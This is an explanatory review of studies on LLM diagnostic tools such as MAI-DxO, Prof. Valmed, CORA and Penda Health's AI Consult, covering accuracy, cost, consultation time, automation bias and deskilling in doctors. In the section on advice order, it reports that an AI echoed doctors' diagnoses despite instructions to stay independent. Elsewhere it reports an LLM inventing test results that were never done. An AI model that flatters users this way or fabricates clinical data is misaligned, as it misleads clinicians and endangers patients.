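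### What the *Science* version found

In the first results, which appeared in 2025, the most accurate version of MAI-DxO solved 85.5% of the cases by running several panels and combining their answers. The 21 doctors in the comparison, all generalists from the US or UK with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 19.9%. They weren't allowed to look anything up, because the published cases were online, whereas a GP with such a puzzling patient would at least consult a textbook.

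The version that *Science* published on 22 October 2026 addressed this objection by including doctors who could use textbooks and the internet. They solved 36.1% of the NEJM cases, compared with 22.3% for doctors without those resources and 83.2% for MAI-DxO. The paper also added 325 emergency admissions, which EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes as more typical. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly, compared with 46.8% for the doctors.

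The emergency result is more relevant to general practice, though patients admitted to hospital are still much sicker than most of a GP's patients. The doctors did better on these cases than on the NEJM cases, and the gap narrowed from 47 percentage points to about 34.

The 21 models that Rao and colleagues tested did badly on early differentials under all-or-nothing scoring. In SDBench, however, a poor first list matters little if the next question improves it. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* reports that the 21 models did better on questions about which tests to order than on the differential, which is at least consistent with Microsoft's results.

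### How much the panel adds

Much of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the underlying LLM. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives results for several models on the NEJM cases, with and without the panel.

| Model | With a short, simple prompt | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
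| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% |

The panel helped the weakest model most, raising its score by more than 20 points, but GPT-5 without the panel still did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with it. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5 but scored lower without the panel and higher with it. This may be because GPT-5.5 stopped too early when it had only a short prompt and the panel made it continue, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

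On the emergency cases, the panel made little difference to GPT-5's accuracy or cost. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% at a similar cost with or without the panel.

Microsoft's researchers told TechCrunch that gains naturally shrink as models approach the maximum possible score, and that the panel also helps balance accuracy against cost. Shrinking gains could explain the emergency results if some records don't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, which would put the maximum well below 100%. Balancing cost doesn't explain them, because the panel barely changed the cost of those cases. A GP's patients are rarely as puzzling as those in the NEJM, so a good general model with a simple prompt might do almost as well as the full system in general practice.

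### Was the comparison fair to the doctors?

The doctors worked on only 56 of the 304 NEJM cases, while the AI's score covers all 304. These 56 were the most recent, from 2024 and 2025, and the developers had kept them hidden until the design was final. Nori and colleagues report that AI systems tended to do better on these cases than on the full set, so scoring everyone on the same 56 would probably have widened the gap. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, because a score of 36% on 56 cases has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, far smaller than the 47-point difference.

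Keeping these cases back also guarded against memorisation, because most appeared after the training data of the models in the 2025 version ended. That protection is weaker for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. But GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 without the panel, when it should have done better if it had memorised the cases.

A more serious objection is that the comparison included no specialists or teams. In an ordinary hospital, a generalist who suspected an unusual cancer would refer the patient to a cancer specialist, who would arrange the later tests. Nori and colleagues accept this. They say they chose generalists because the cases cover more fields than any single doctor could be expected to master. They also ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. The individual generalist is the right comparison for a GP working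 alone in a ten-minute appointment, but deciding whether the system could replace a referral requires comparing it with a team.

The three permitted actions also exclude referring the patient and asking them to come back in two weeks, both of which are usual options for a GP. A GP who recognised that the man in Argentina urgently needed a lung specialist would have made a good decision but earned no credit on SDBench. Waiting can also be a cheap and informative test, since many illnesses either clear up or develop clearer symptoms within two weeks.

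None of the NEJM patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease in someone who doesn't have one, and that its advantage might not extend to everyday conditions. The emergency cases partly address the second concern, but they are little help in measuring false alarms because nearly everyone admitted to hospital has something wrong. In general practice, where most patients have nothing serious, a system that keeps looking until it finds a disease could do a lot of harm through false alarms.

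The simulated patient is also easier to question than a real one. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised older tests of medical AI, saying "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). SDBench improves on those tests in this respect, but it still opens with a short summary. The Gatekeeper also answers in clinical language and never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question. The Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which simulated patients did much better than real people, suggests that these differences could matter a great deal.

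Typing may have put the doctors at a disadvantage too. In the 2025 version, each doctor worked through an average of 36 cases by text chat, spending 11.8 minutes on a case with no time limit. That is close to the length of a GP visit, but a doctor in an experiment has less reason to persist than one treating a sick patient.

### Accuracy and cost

Lapid reports that diagnosis cost less when MAI-DxO planned it than when doctors did, which is true of some settings but not of the most accurate one. The 2025 version, which ran on o3, shows the trade-off between cost and accuracy most clearly.

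| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With a budget, MAI-DxO was far more accurate than the doctors and cost about $570 less per case. The combined panels cost more than twice as much as the doctors. The *Science* version has a similar trade-off, with a cheaper setting that solved 81% of the NEJM cases, only about two points below the main result.

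Moving from the budget setting to the combined panels raises accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and adds $4,788 to every case, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. That may be worth paying for a treatable cancer, but not for a condition the doctor would manage the same way without a diagnosis. The gain also amounts to only 17 of the 304 cases.

GPT-4o spent slightly less than the doctors and solved more than twice as many cases, so spending can't be the main reason the doctors scored so much lower. GPT-4o may have had more knowledge of rare diseases, chosen more useful tests, or both.

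These figures are estimates of what visits and tests would cost. Сизов mistakenly describes them as the cost of running the AI, which was only about 15 cents a case in 2025. Nori and colleagues call their estimates a first approximation, because prices vary and the totals leave out costs such as the patient's travel. They counted costs mainly to discourage the AI from ordering every available scan.

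The price of a test is also an incomplete measure of its burden on the patient. Nori and colleagues write that a practical system would have to consider factors such as discomfort, risk, waiting times and whether a test is available nearby. Waiting is especially important in general practice. In SDBench a result arrives immediately, so it makes sense to order one test and see the result before choosing the next. If the breathless man's GP did this, each round could take days or weeks. Ordering four blood tests at once may cost more, but it could save him three trips to the surgery.

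### Twenty-five questions in a short visit

For short appointments, the most important difference in the *Science* paper is the number of questions. The doctors asked an average of 5.6 before ordering their first test, and MAI-DxO asked 25.5. The table shows how long these questions would take in a real conversation. The middle row is based on 20 seconds per question and answer.

| Time per question and answer | Doctors (5.6 questions) | MAI-DxO (25.5 questions) |
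|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 1.9 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 40 seconds | 3.7 minutes | 17.0 minutes |

If each of MAI-DxO's questions took 20 seconds, they would fill an average British GP consultation, leaving no time to order tests, explain anything or write a prescription. They would take up nearly half of a typical US visit. Frightened or talkative patients would probably take longer than 20 seconds per question. Some of the questions also concern the physical examination, and listening to the heart and lungs takes longer than getting a yes-or-no answer.

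The benchmark's pricing favors long questioning because extra questions within a visit are free. Charging for time wouldn't change the totals much, though. If a $300 visit lasts 18 minutes, each minute costs about $17, and MAI-DxO's 20 extra questions cost about $110, much less than an unnecessary scan. If the extra questions replace expensive tests, longer appointments for puzzling patients could pay for themselves. But a GP with a full waiting room still can't provide the extra minutes.

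It also isn't clear how much the extra questions contribute to the accuracy. MAI-DxO and the doctors differ in medical knowledge as well as in the number of questions, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. In the Boston study of AMIE, further questions improved the differential only in the chats where AMIE's first choice turned out to be right. A useful experiment would limit MAI-DxO to six questions before the first test and measure how far its accuracy fell. Doctors might also ask more than 5.6 questions when speaking, which is faster than typing.

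A GP with two minutes for questions needs the six best ones, and LLMs may be poor at choosing them. *Asking the Right Questions* (2025) tested LLMs on writing lists of questions that a doctor should answer when referring a patient to a specialist. The lists were complete, but too long and poorly ordered by importance. A GP who asked only the first six questions on such a list could miss the most important one. For the breathless man, a question about past operations on his hands might be 19th in a list of 25.

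The alternative is to ask most of the questions outside the appointment. An interview beforehand, like AMIE's, could cover the history, and software that reads the patient's record could answer other questions. If these two sources answered 20 of the 25 questions, the GP would have five left, about as many as the doctors in the study asked. Ideally, these would be the questions that need a physical examination or a clinician's judgement about whether an earlier answer makes sense.

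### The planned study in Boston

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where Google tested AMIE. Lapid reports that the researchers will examine how well it can sort patients by urgency in emergency department waiting rooms. King told TechCrunch that the study will also include urgent care clinics, and that Microsoft believes it will be the largest of its kind. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft gave no start date. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박정민, 2026) reports that the company also intends to share the benchmark's evaluation code and its method of estimating costs with researchers. Other groups should then be able to test their own systems in the same way.

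Patients will receive their usual care. Those who agree will also interact with MAI-DxO, and the researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' independent assessments. This should give a cleaner comparison than the AMIE study, whose clinicians received the AI's output before the visit. Patients in a waiting room also have time to answer the system's 25 questions. But the study can't show whether MAI-DxO's advice would improve care, because the doctors won't act on it.

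The study will also have no Gatekeeper. If MAI-DxO recommends a scan that the doctors don't order, it will have no result to use in choosing the next step, and the researchers may never learn whether the scan would have found anything.

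## What doctors do with the advice

Outside a study like the one planned in Boston, a doctor who sees AI advice has to decide whether to follow it. If the breathless man's GP thinks he has lung disease but an LLM suggests amyloidosis, the suggestion helps the patient only if the GP takes it seriously enough to order a test.

An LLM's advice affects a diagnosis only when the doctor changes their mind. The change helps if the doctor was wrong and the advice was good, and does harm if the doctor was right. When the doctor and the LLM agree, the diagnosis stays the same, but the advice still takes time to read and may make the doctor more confident. An LLM that diagnoses more accurately than doctors on its own may therefore add little when they use it.

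### Two early trials

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate, while the other half had only the usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

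These scores cover more than whether the final diagnosis was correct. The doctors had to write down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps, and more than half of the points were for the findings. An LLM can do very well on such a scale by filling in every part at length, so the scores may exaggerate GPT-4's lead at naming the disease. Even so, doctors with access to GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it.

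Goh and colleagues suggest that how the prompts were worded may explain this. They had refined their own prompt for GPT-4, whereas the doctors wrote theirs themselves, and 28% of the doctors had used an LLM once or never. Doctors who used LLMs at least monthly gained about 5 points from GPT-4 and the others gained none, but the groups were too small to tell whether the difference was real.

An earlier Google study, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), had a better result. Twenty US doctors worked on 302 NEJM case conferences. For each case, one doctor listed up to ten diagnoses unaided and then revised the list using search tools. A second doctor did the same with an LLM that Google had adapted for medicine.

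| Who made the list | Lists with the correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 34–36% |
| Doctors with search tools | 44.4% |
| Doctors with the LLM | 51.7% |
| The LLM alone | 59.1% |

Doctors did about 7 percentage points better with the LLM than with search tools, but still worse than the LLM by itself.

The trials differed in how doctors got the advice. Google's software had already loaded the case and suggested a first question, which asked for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them. The doctors therefore started with that list, whereas those in the GPT-4 trial got only what they thought to ask for. Google's cases were also harder, which left more room for the advice to help.

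McDuff and colleagues warned the doctors in their study not to ask the LLM about anything missing from the case, because doctors in a pilot study had asked for particular test results and the LLM had made them up. A GP who asks an LLM about a blood test that nobody has done could also get a made-up result.

### The same accuracy in half the time

The ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer, Knitza and colleagues posted in August 2026, tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based tool that is EU-certified as a medical product and that European clinics can already buy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 doctors in Germany and Norway diagnosed three published cases. Half of the doctors used Prof. Valmed and half used their usual resources. Only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists, who specialise in diseases of the joints and immune system.

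One case involved a 61-year-old man with ringing in his ears, hearing loss, painful joints, blurred vision and red eyes. He had Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammation of the eyes and inner ears. Like the breathless man, he might have seen a different specialist for each complaint.

All the doctors first answered unaided. The table combines MedPage Today's figures with those in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

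| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first choice before any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first choice after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among three after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Accuracy rose by about the same amount in both groups. The 10-point difference in the third row was not statistically significant, but 82 doctors and three cases give only about 120 answers per group, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of that size in either direction.

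Prof. Valmed alone put the correct diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, so these doctors did as well as their tool. Unlike GPT-4 in the earlier trial, it had no large advantage over them that they failed to use. A tool that always solved one of the three cases and never the other two would also score 33.3%, and results from three cases are weak evidence of how it would do on a fourth.

The clearest result is the time saved, 112 seconds, which is nearly a fifth of a 10-minute consultation and about a tenth of an 18-minute one. At 20 seconds per question and answer, the GP could ask five or six more questions, about as many as the doctors in the MAI-DxO study asked before their first test.

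But this saving applies only to a doctor who would otherwise have searched for the answer. A GP who wouldn't have looked anything up spends 94 seconds more. The GP's chance of being right on a case like these rises from about 22% to 33%, which works out to 14 minutes of looking things up for each additional correct diagnosis, compared with 29 minutes using the usual resources. Some of the gain in both groups may have come simply from thinking about the case again.

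The 94 seconds are well spent on a puzzling patient, and may determine whether the GP looks anything up during the visit. For a patient with a sore throat, they are mostly wasted. The trial also began with a written case. In a real visit, the GP would have to type in the findings first, unless the tool could take them from the record or from an interview beforehand.

Speed is also less valuable if it makes doctors stop too soon. Doctors became more overconfident after using Prof. Valmed. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while the accuracy of their first-choice diagnoses rose from 22% to 33%. The other group showed the same pattern, so this isn't specific to AI. But the researchers also found signs of substantial over-reliance on Prof. Valmed, and few signs that doctors ignored good advice.

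AI doesn't always save time, either. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested an LLM with medical students, also on rheumatology cases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues report that students with the LLM were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the LLM alone. But they took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for students with conventional resources. The extra time may have allowed them to improve on the LLM's answers, although the researchers didn't set out to test that.

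### Good advice ignored

With newer models, doctors who use an LLM are still less accurate than the LLM alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases with 97 doctors, most of them in France. Doctors in the AI group gave their own answer, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise. Their top-3 accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

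This is a large improvement, but the comparison favored AI because the other group had no search tools or reference works. Bentegeac and colleagues also report that the AI group's accuracy was only 25.4% before the doctors saw the suggestions, well below the other group's. Doctors who know help is coming may put less effort into their first answer. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a better measure of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

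The main loss came from doctors not taking good advice. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but the doctor's final answer was correct in only 85 of them. A better model would not have helped in the other 93, because GPT-5 had already given the doctor the correct diagnosis.

Only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion, but the risk when GPT-5 is wrong could be much higher than 1 in 69. These 69 answers make up roughly a quarter of the AI group's cases, which matches the share that its doctors got right at first. The count therefore probably includes many cases in which GPT-5's suggestion was also correct and couldn't have misled the doctor.

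### Bad advice accepted

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of skin disease, gives a fuller account of both kinds of mistake. The researchers built a tool called CORA, which searches guidelines and textbooks and answers with links to the passages it used. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Any wrong answers from CORA were its own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers.

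Doctors' accuracy across the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. With its help, 110 answers went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Every doctor but one did at least as well with CORA as without it.

The last two rows of this table, calculated from the study's counts, show how the doctors would have done if they had used CORA differently.

| How the doctors use CORA | Correct answers |
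|---|---|
| Ignore it | 70.8% |
| Decide case by case (what they did) | 82.6% |
| Always follow it | 87.5% |
| Follow it only when it is right | 94.0% |

The doctors would have scored higher by always following CORA than by using their judgement, but that doesn't make always following it a good policy for a clinic. The study used only exam questions for which CORA had rated its evidence as sufficient, which were fewer than half of the original collection. The questions also came with a list of options that included the right answer, which doctors don't have with real patients. Still, the gap between 82.6% and 94.0% is a useful measure of how much accuracy doctors lose because they can't tell good advice from bad.

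When the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to the correct answer in 64.3% of cases. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 64.6% of cases. The doctors were therefore using some judgement, but they ignored about a third of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes and followed about a third of the advice that contradicted their correct answers.

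Sources are supposed to help with exactly this problem, and they did so only partly.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

A source that seemed to support a correct answer made doctors much more likely to accept it. A source that seemed to support a wrong answer was associated with an equally strong tendency to accept it. A passage can be about the disease or drug in the answer without showing that the answer is right. Suppose CORA's answer for the breathless man were lung disease, with a link to a guideline that lists breathlessness as a symptom of lung disease. The guideline would be accurate, but it would not be evidence against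 heart failure.

The second row covers only 48 decisions, so the exact percentages could easily be different in a larger study. Chanda and colleagues also didn't control which answers came with convincing sources. A doctor who already found CORA's wrong answer persuasive may have judged its sources more kindly, in which case the sources were not the cause. Because every doctor saw the sources, the study can't show whether CORA would have done better or worse without them.

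### Why checking is hard

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) offers an explanation for these results. In screening, AI helps most when its advice is easy to check. When software marks a possible growth on a video of the bowel, the doctor can look at that spot. But checking a diagnosis suggested by an LLM takes much the same reasoning as reaching it would have taken.

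Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, and no trial has tested it directly, but it fits the way doctors catch mistakes. In one trial, an LLM wrote that a patient had a fever, and a doctor corrected it because the vignette gave a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C). That check takes a second. Checking whether amyloidosis explains the breathless man's symptoms takes longer, because the GP has to know what the disease does, find out whether the man also has diabetes, and consider other causes for his numb feet. A GP who could do all this quickly would have needed the advice less.

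In a short visit, the GP may have to accept or reject an LLM's suggestion largely by how plausible it sounds. This favours common diseases that the GP already had in mind. The GP is most likely to reject unfamiliar suggestions, even though they are the main reason for asking an LLM.

### Planted errors and trained doctors

The dermatology study could only examine the mistakes that CORA happened to make. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which researchers deliberately added errors to the AI's advice. The 44 doctors, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received versions with serious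 errors in three of the six vignettes.

The doctors who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. Their first choices were correct 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. If these averages cover all six vignettes and the errors affected only the three that contained them, the drop on those three was about twice the average drop.

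The advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician. Most of the doctors could solve the vignettes when given good advice, so many of the failures were probably due to over-reliance on the advice.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Every doctor had taken the course, so it also can't show how much the course helped. Sánchez points out that the training did not prevent the problem, but that this doesn't make training useless. The advice also contained an error in every second case, far more often than a good tool's should. Doctors who see errors that often have more chances to become suspicious, while those who rarely see them may stop looking.

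Experience protects doctors from wrong advice, but only a little. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. In a different experiment, wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert, so some of the effect may come from the ordinary difficulty of disagreeing with a confident colleague.

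AI can also mislead by leaving something out. In a small study, ten British breast-screening readers detected 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they had its prompts. The researchers had chosen an unusually large number of cases that the AI got wrong, and spotting a tumour is a different task from thinking of a disease. But an LLM's list could have a similar effect. If it gives the breathless man's GP ten plausible diagnoses that don't include amyloidosis, the GP may be less likely to think of it.

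### Whether doctors lose skills

Doctors who use AI every day might also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen, but it was switched on only on certain days, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it.

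In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study compares two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, and no centre went without AI for comparison. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been sent for the examination, so other differences between the patients could have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in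 London, also cautions against attributing the drop to AI alone.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). They were rare enough that the study could have missed a change, but it found no sign that the doctors began to overlook them.

A later Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

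| Colonoscopies with a growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish one. But Pedersen and colleagues counted only growths of at least 5 mm, and in an earlier trial described by Sánchez, much of AI's benefit came from smaller ones. If doctors had stopped noticing the smaller growths, this trial wouldn't have shown it. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

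The evidence on skill loss is therefore mixed even for colonoscopy, and it may not apply to a GP who uses an LLM. Finding a growth on a screen depends on sustained attention, which may slip quickly when software shares the task. Forming a differential diagnosis depends more on knowledge, so a GP's skill at it might fade slowly, or even improve if the LLM keeps suggesting diseases the GP had forgotten. Sánchez searched for studies of clinicians' unassisted performance after using AI and found only the Polish one, so nobody yet knows whether GPs' diagnostic skills will fade or improve.

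### Ways of presenting the advice

The most obvious protection against bad advice is for the doctor to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 US doctors and the six vignettes Goh and colleagues had used. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group wrote down their own answers using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions to compare its analysis with the doctor's.

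Doctors scored an average of 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, which was not a significant difference. Both scores were better than the 75% that the doctors who went first had scored before seeing the AI's answer. The AI alone scored about 87%, so the doctors again did not improve on it.

The doctors did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, when the AI went first. This suggests that doctors do worse after committing to an answer, since a doctor who has written down lung disease may be reluctant to cross it out. Doctors also answered first in the nephrology trial, and they rejected about half of the good advice they needed.

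It is less clear whether committing to an answer before seeing the AI's protects doctors against bad advice. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the trial that did plant them didn't compare doctors who answered first with doctors who saw the AI's answer first. When the doctors answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 12. A trial with planted errors and a random order would show how many such declines a different order could prevent.

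The order matters for the AI too. The doctors who went first pasted their answers into the chat together with the case. In a sample of these chats, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen them. LLMs tend to agree with their users, and the AI did so here despite instructions to ignore the doctor's answer. A GP who types "I think this is lung disease, what do you think?" may therefore get agreement rather than a second opinion. The software should give the LLM the case first and show it the GP's diagnosis only after it has made its own list, which takes no extra time.

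The AI could also criticise the doctor's diagnosis instead of proposing its own. For the breathless man, it might point out that lung disease doesn't explain his numb feet. This could be easier to check than a new diagnosis, because the GP only has to consider one finding. Everett and colleagues' system included such criticism in a table that showed where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, and the evidence for and against each diagnosis. But the system also proposed diagnoses, so the trial can't show what the criticism added. The AI left out the table in 10% of the cases where the doctor went first.

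Doctors did better with this system than doctors in the earlier trial did with plain GPT-4, and Everett and colleagues credit the system's design. The design may be the reason, but the new trial had no group using plain GPT-4, and its doctors were more used to LLMs than doctors had been a year earlier.

Time is the main obstacle to using such a system in a short visit.

| Average time per written case | With AI | Without AI |
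|---|---|---|
| ALLIANCE | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Roemer and colleagues (students) | 8.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 8.7 minutes | 9.4 minutes |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 10.5 minutes | Not reported |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 11.5 minutes | Not reported |

These times depend heavily on what the doctors had to write. In ALLIANCE they listed up to three diagnoses with probabilities, whereas doctors in Goh's and Everett's studies also had to give evidence for and against each one. A GP wouldn't write all that down, so would take less time. Still, a full comparison of the doctor's reasoning with the AI's took longer than a British consultation, and the doctors in the trial had no patient to talk to.

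Reading the sources also takes time. Chanda and colleagues expected their sessions to last 20 to 30 minutes, or 75 to 113 seconds per question, including answering it, reading the passages and deciding. The doctors were answering short exam questions, and the software had already highlighted the relevant sentences. A GP who had to find the right sentence in a guideline and compare it with a patient's history would need several minutes for each suggestion. In a 10-minute visit, a GP could realistically do this for one important suggestion, such as a dangerous disease or a drug they have never prescribed, but not for ten.

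Doctors can commit to a diagnosis first much more quickly than they did in the trial. A GP can type "heart failure or lung disease" in a few seconds. The software could then show only the diagnoses the GP hadn't mentioned, and show nothing if it had nothing important to add, much as an alert system in Kenyan clinics is meant to do. No trial described here has tested this shorter version.

Training takes no time from the visit. Besides the trial with planted errors, Bentegeac and colleagues cite one by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country. Doctors in that trial, who had taken an AI course, scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without it. The trial measured how much the LLM helped trained doctors, not how much the training helped. Together, the two trials suggest that trained doctors can gain a great deal from good advice and still follow bad advice. Twenty hours of training is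 also a lot to ask of a GP who already has more work than fits into the day.

An LLM could also show a confidence number next to each diagnosis, so that the GP would know which suggestions to check. The number takes only a second to read, so this would be the best remedy for a short visit if the numbers were reliable. Everett and colleagues propose it for future systems but did not test it. The numbers may not be reliable, since in the Boston study of AMIE, the system's stated confidence rose even when its first choice was wrong.

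## Effects on patients in working clinics

Most of these trials used written cases, so they could not measure effects on patients' health. The largest tests of LLM advice with real patients took place at Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers treat people of all ages, often without a specialist to ask. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour.

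### How AI Consult works

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic health record. The officer types the note as usual. Whenever they leave an important box on the form, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends what they have written so far to GPT-4o. The response takes less than three seconds on average and appears as one of three colours:

- Green is a tick, meaning that the LLM found no problem.
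- Yellow is a bell for a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up for a serious concern. The officer has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the plan unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how the developers arrived at this design. In an earlier version, officers had to press a button to get advice, and many didn't. The developers also considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early tests produced too many red alerts about gaps in the history, so the developers made the threshold for those alerts more lenient. They chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because late advice is little use in a short visit.

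Njeri describes a visit where the tool helped. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. This is one memorable case, so it doesn't show how often the tool helps in this way.

### Errors in nearly 40,000 visits

The study by Korom and colleagues covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the officers in each clinic access to AI Consult. 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had used AI Consult. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

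The last two columns of the table follow from the study's figures for the relative reduction and the number of visits per error avoided.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | about 28% | about 19% |
| Tests | 10% | about 35% | about 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | about 35% | about 29% |
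| Treatment | 13% | about 57% | about 49% |

These gains are large for a tool that responds in seconds, but the raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits that used AI.

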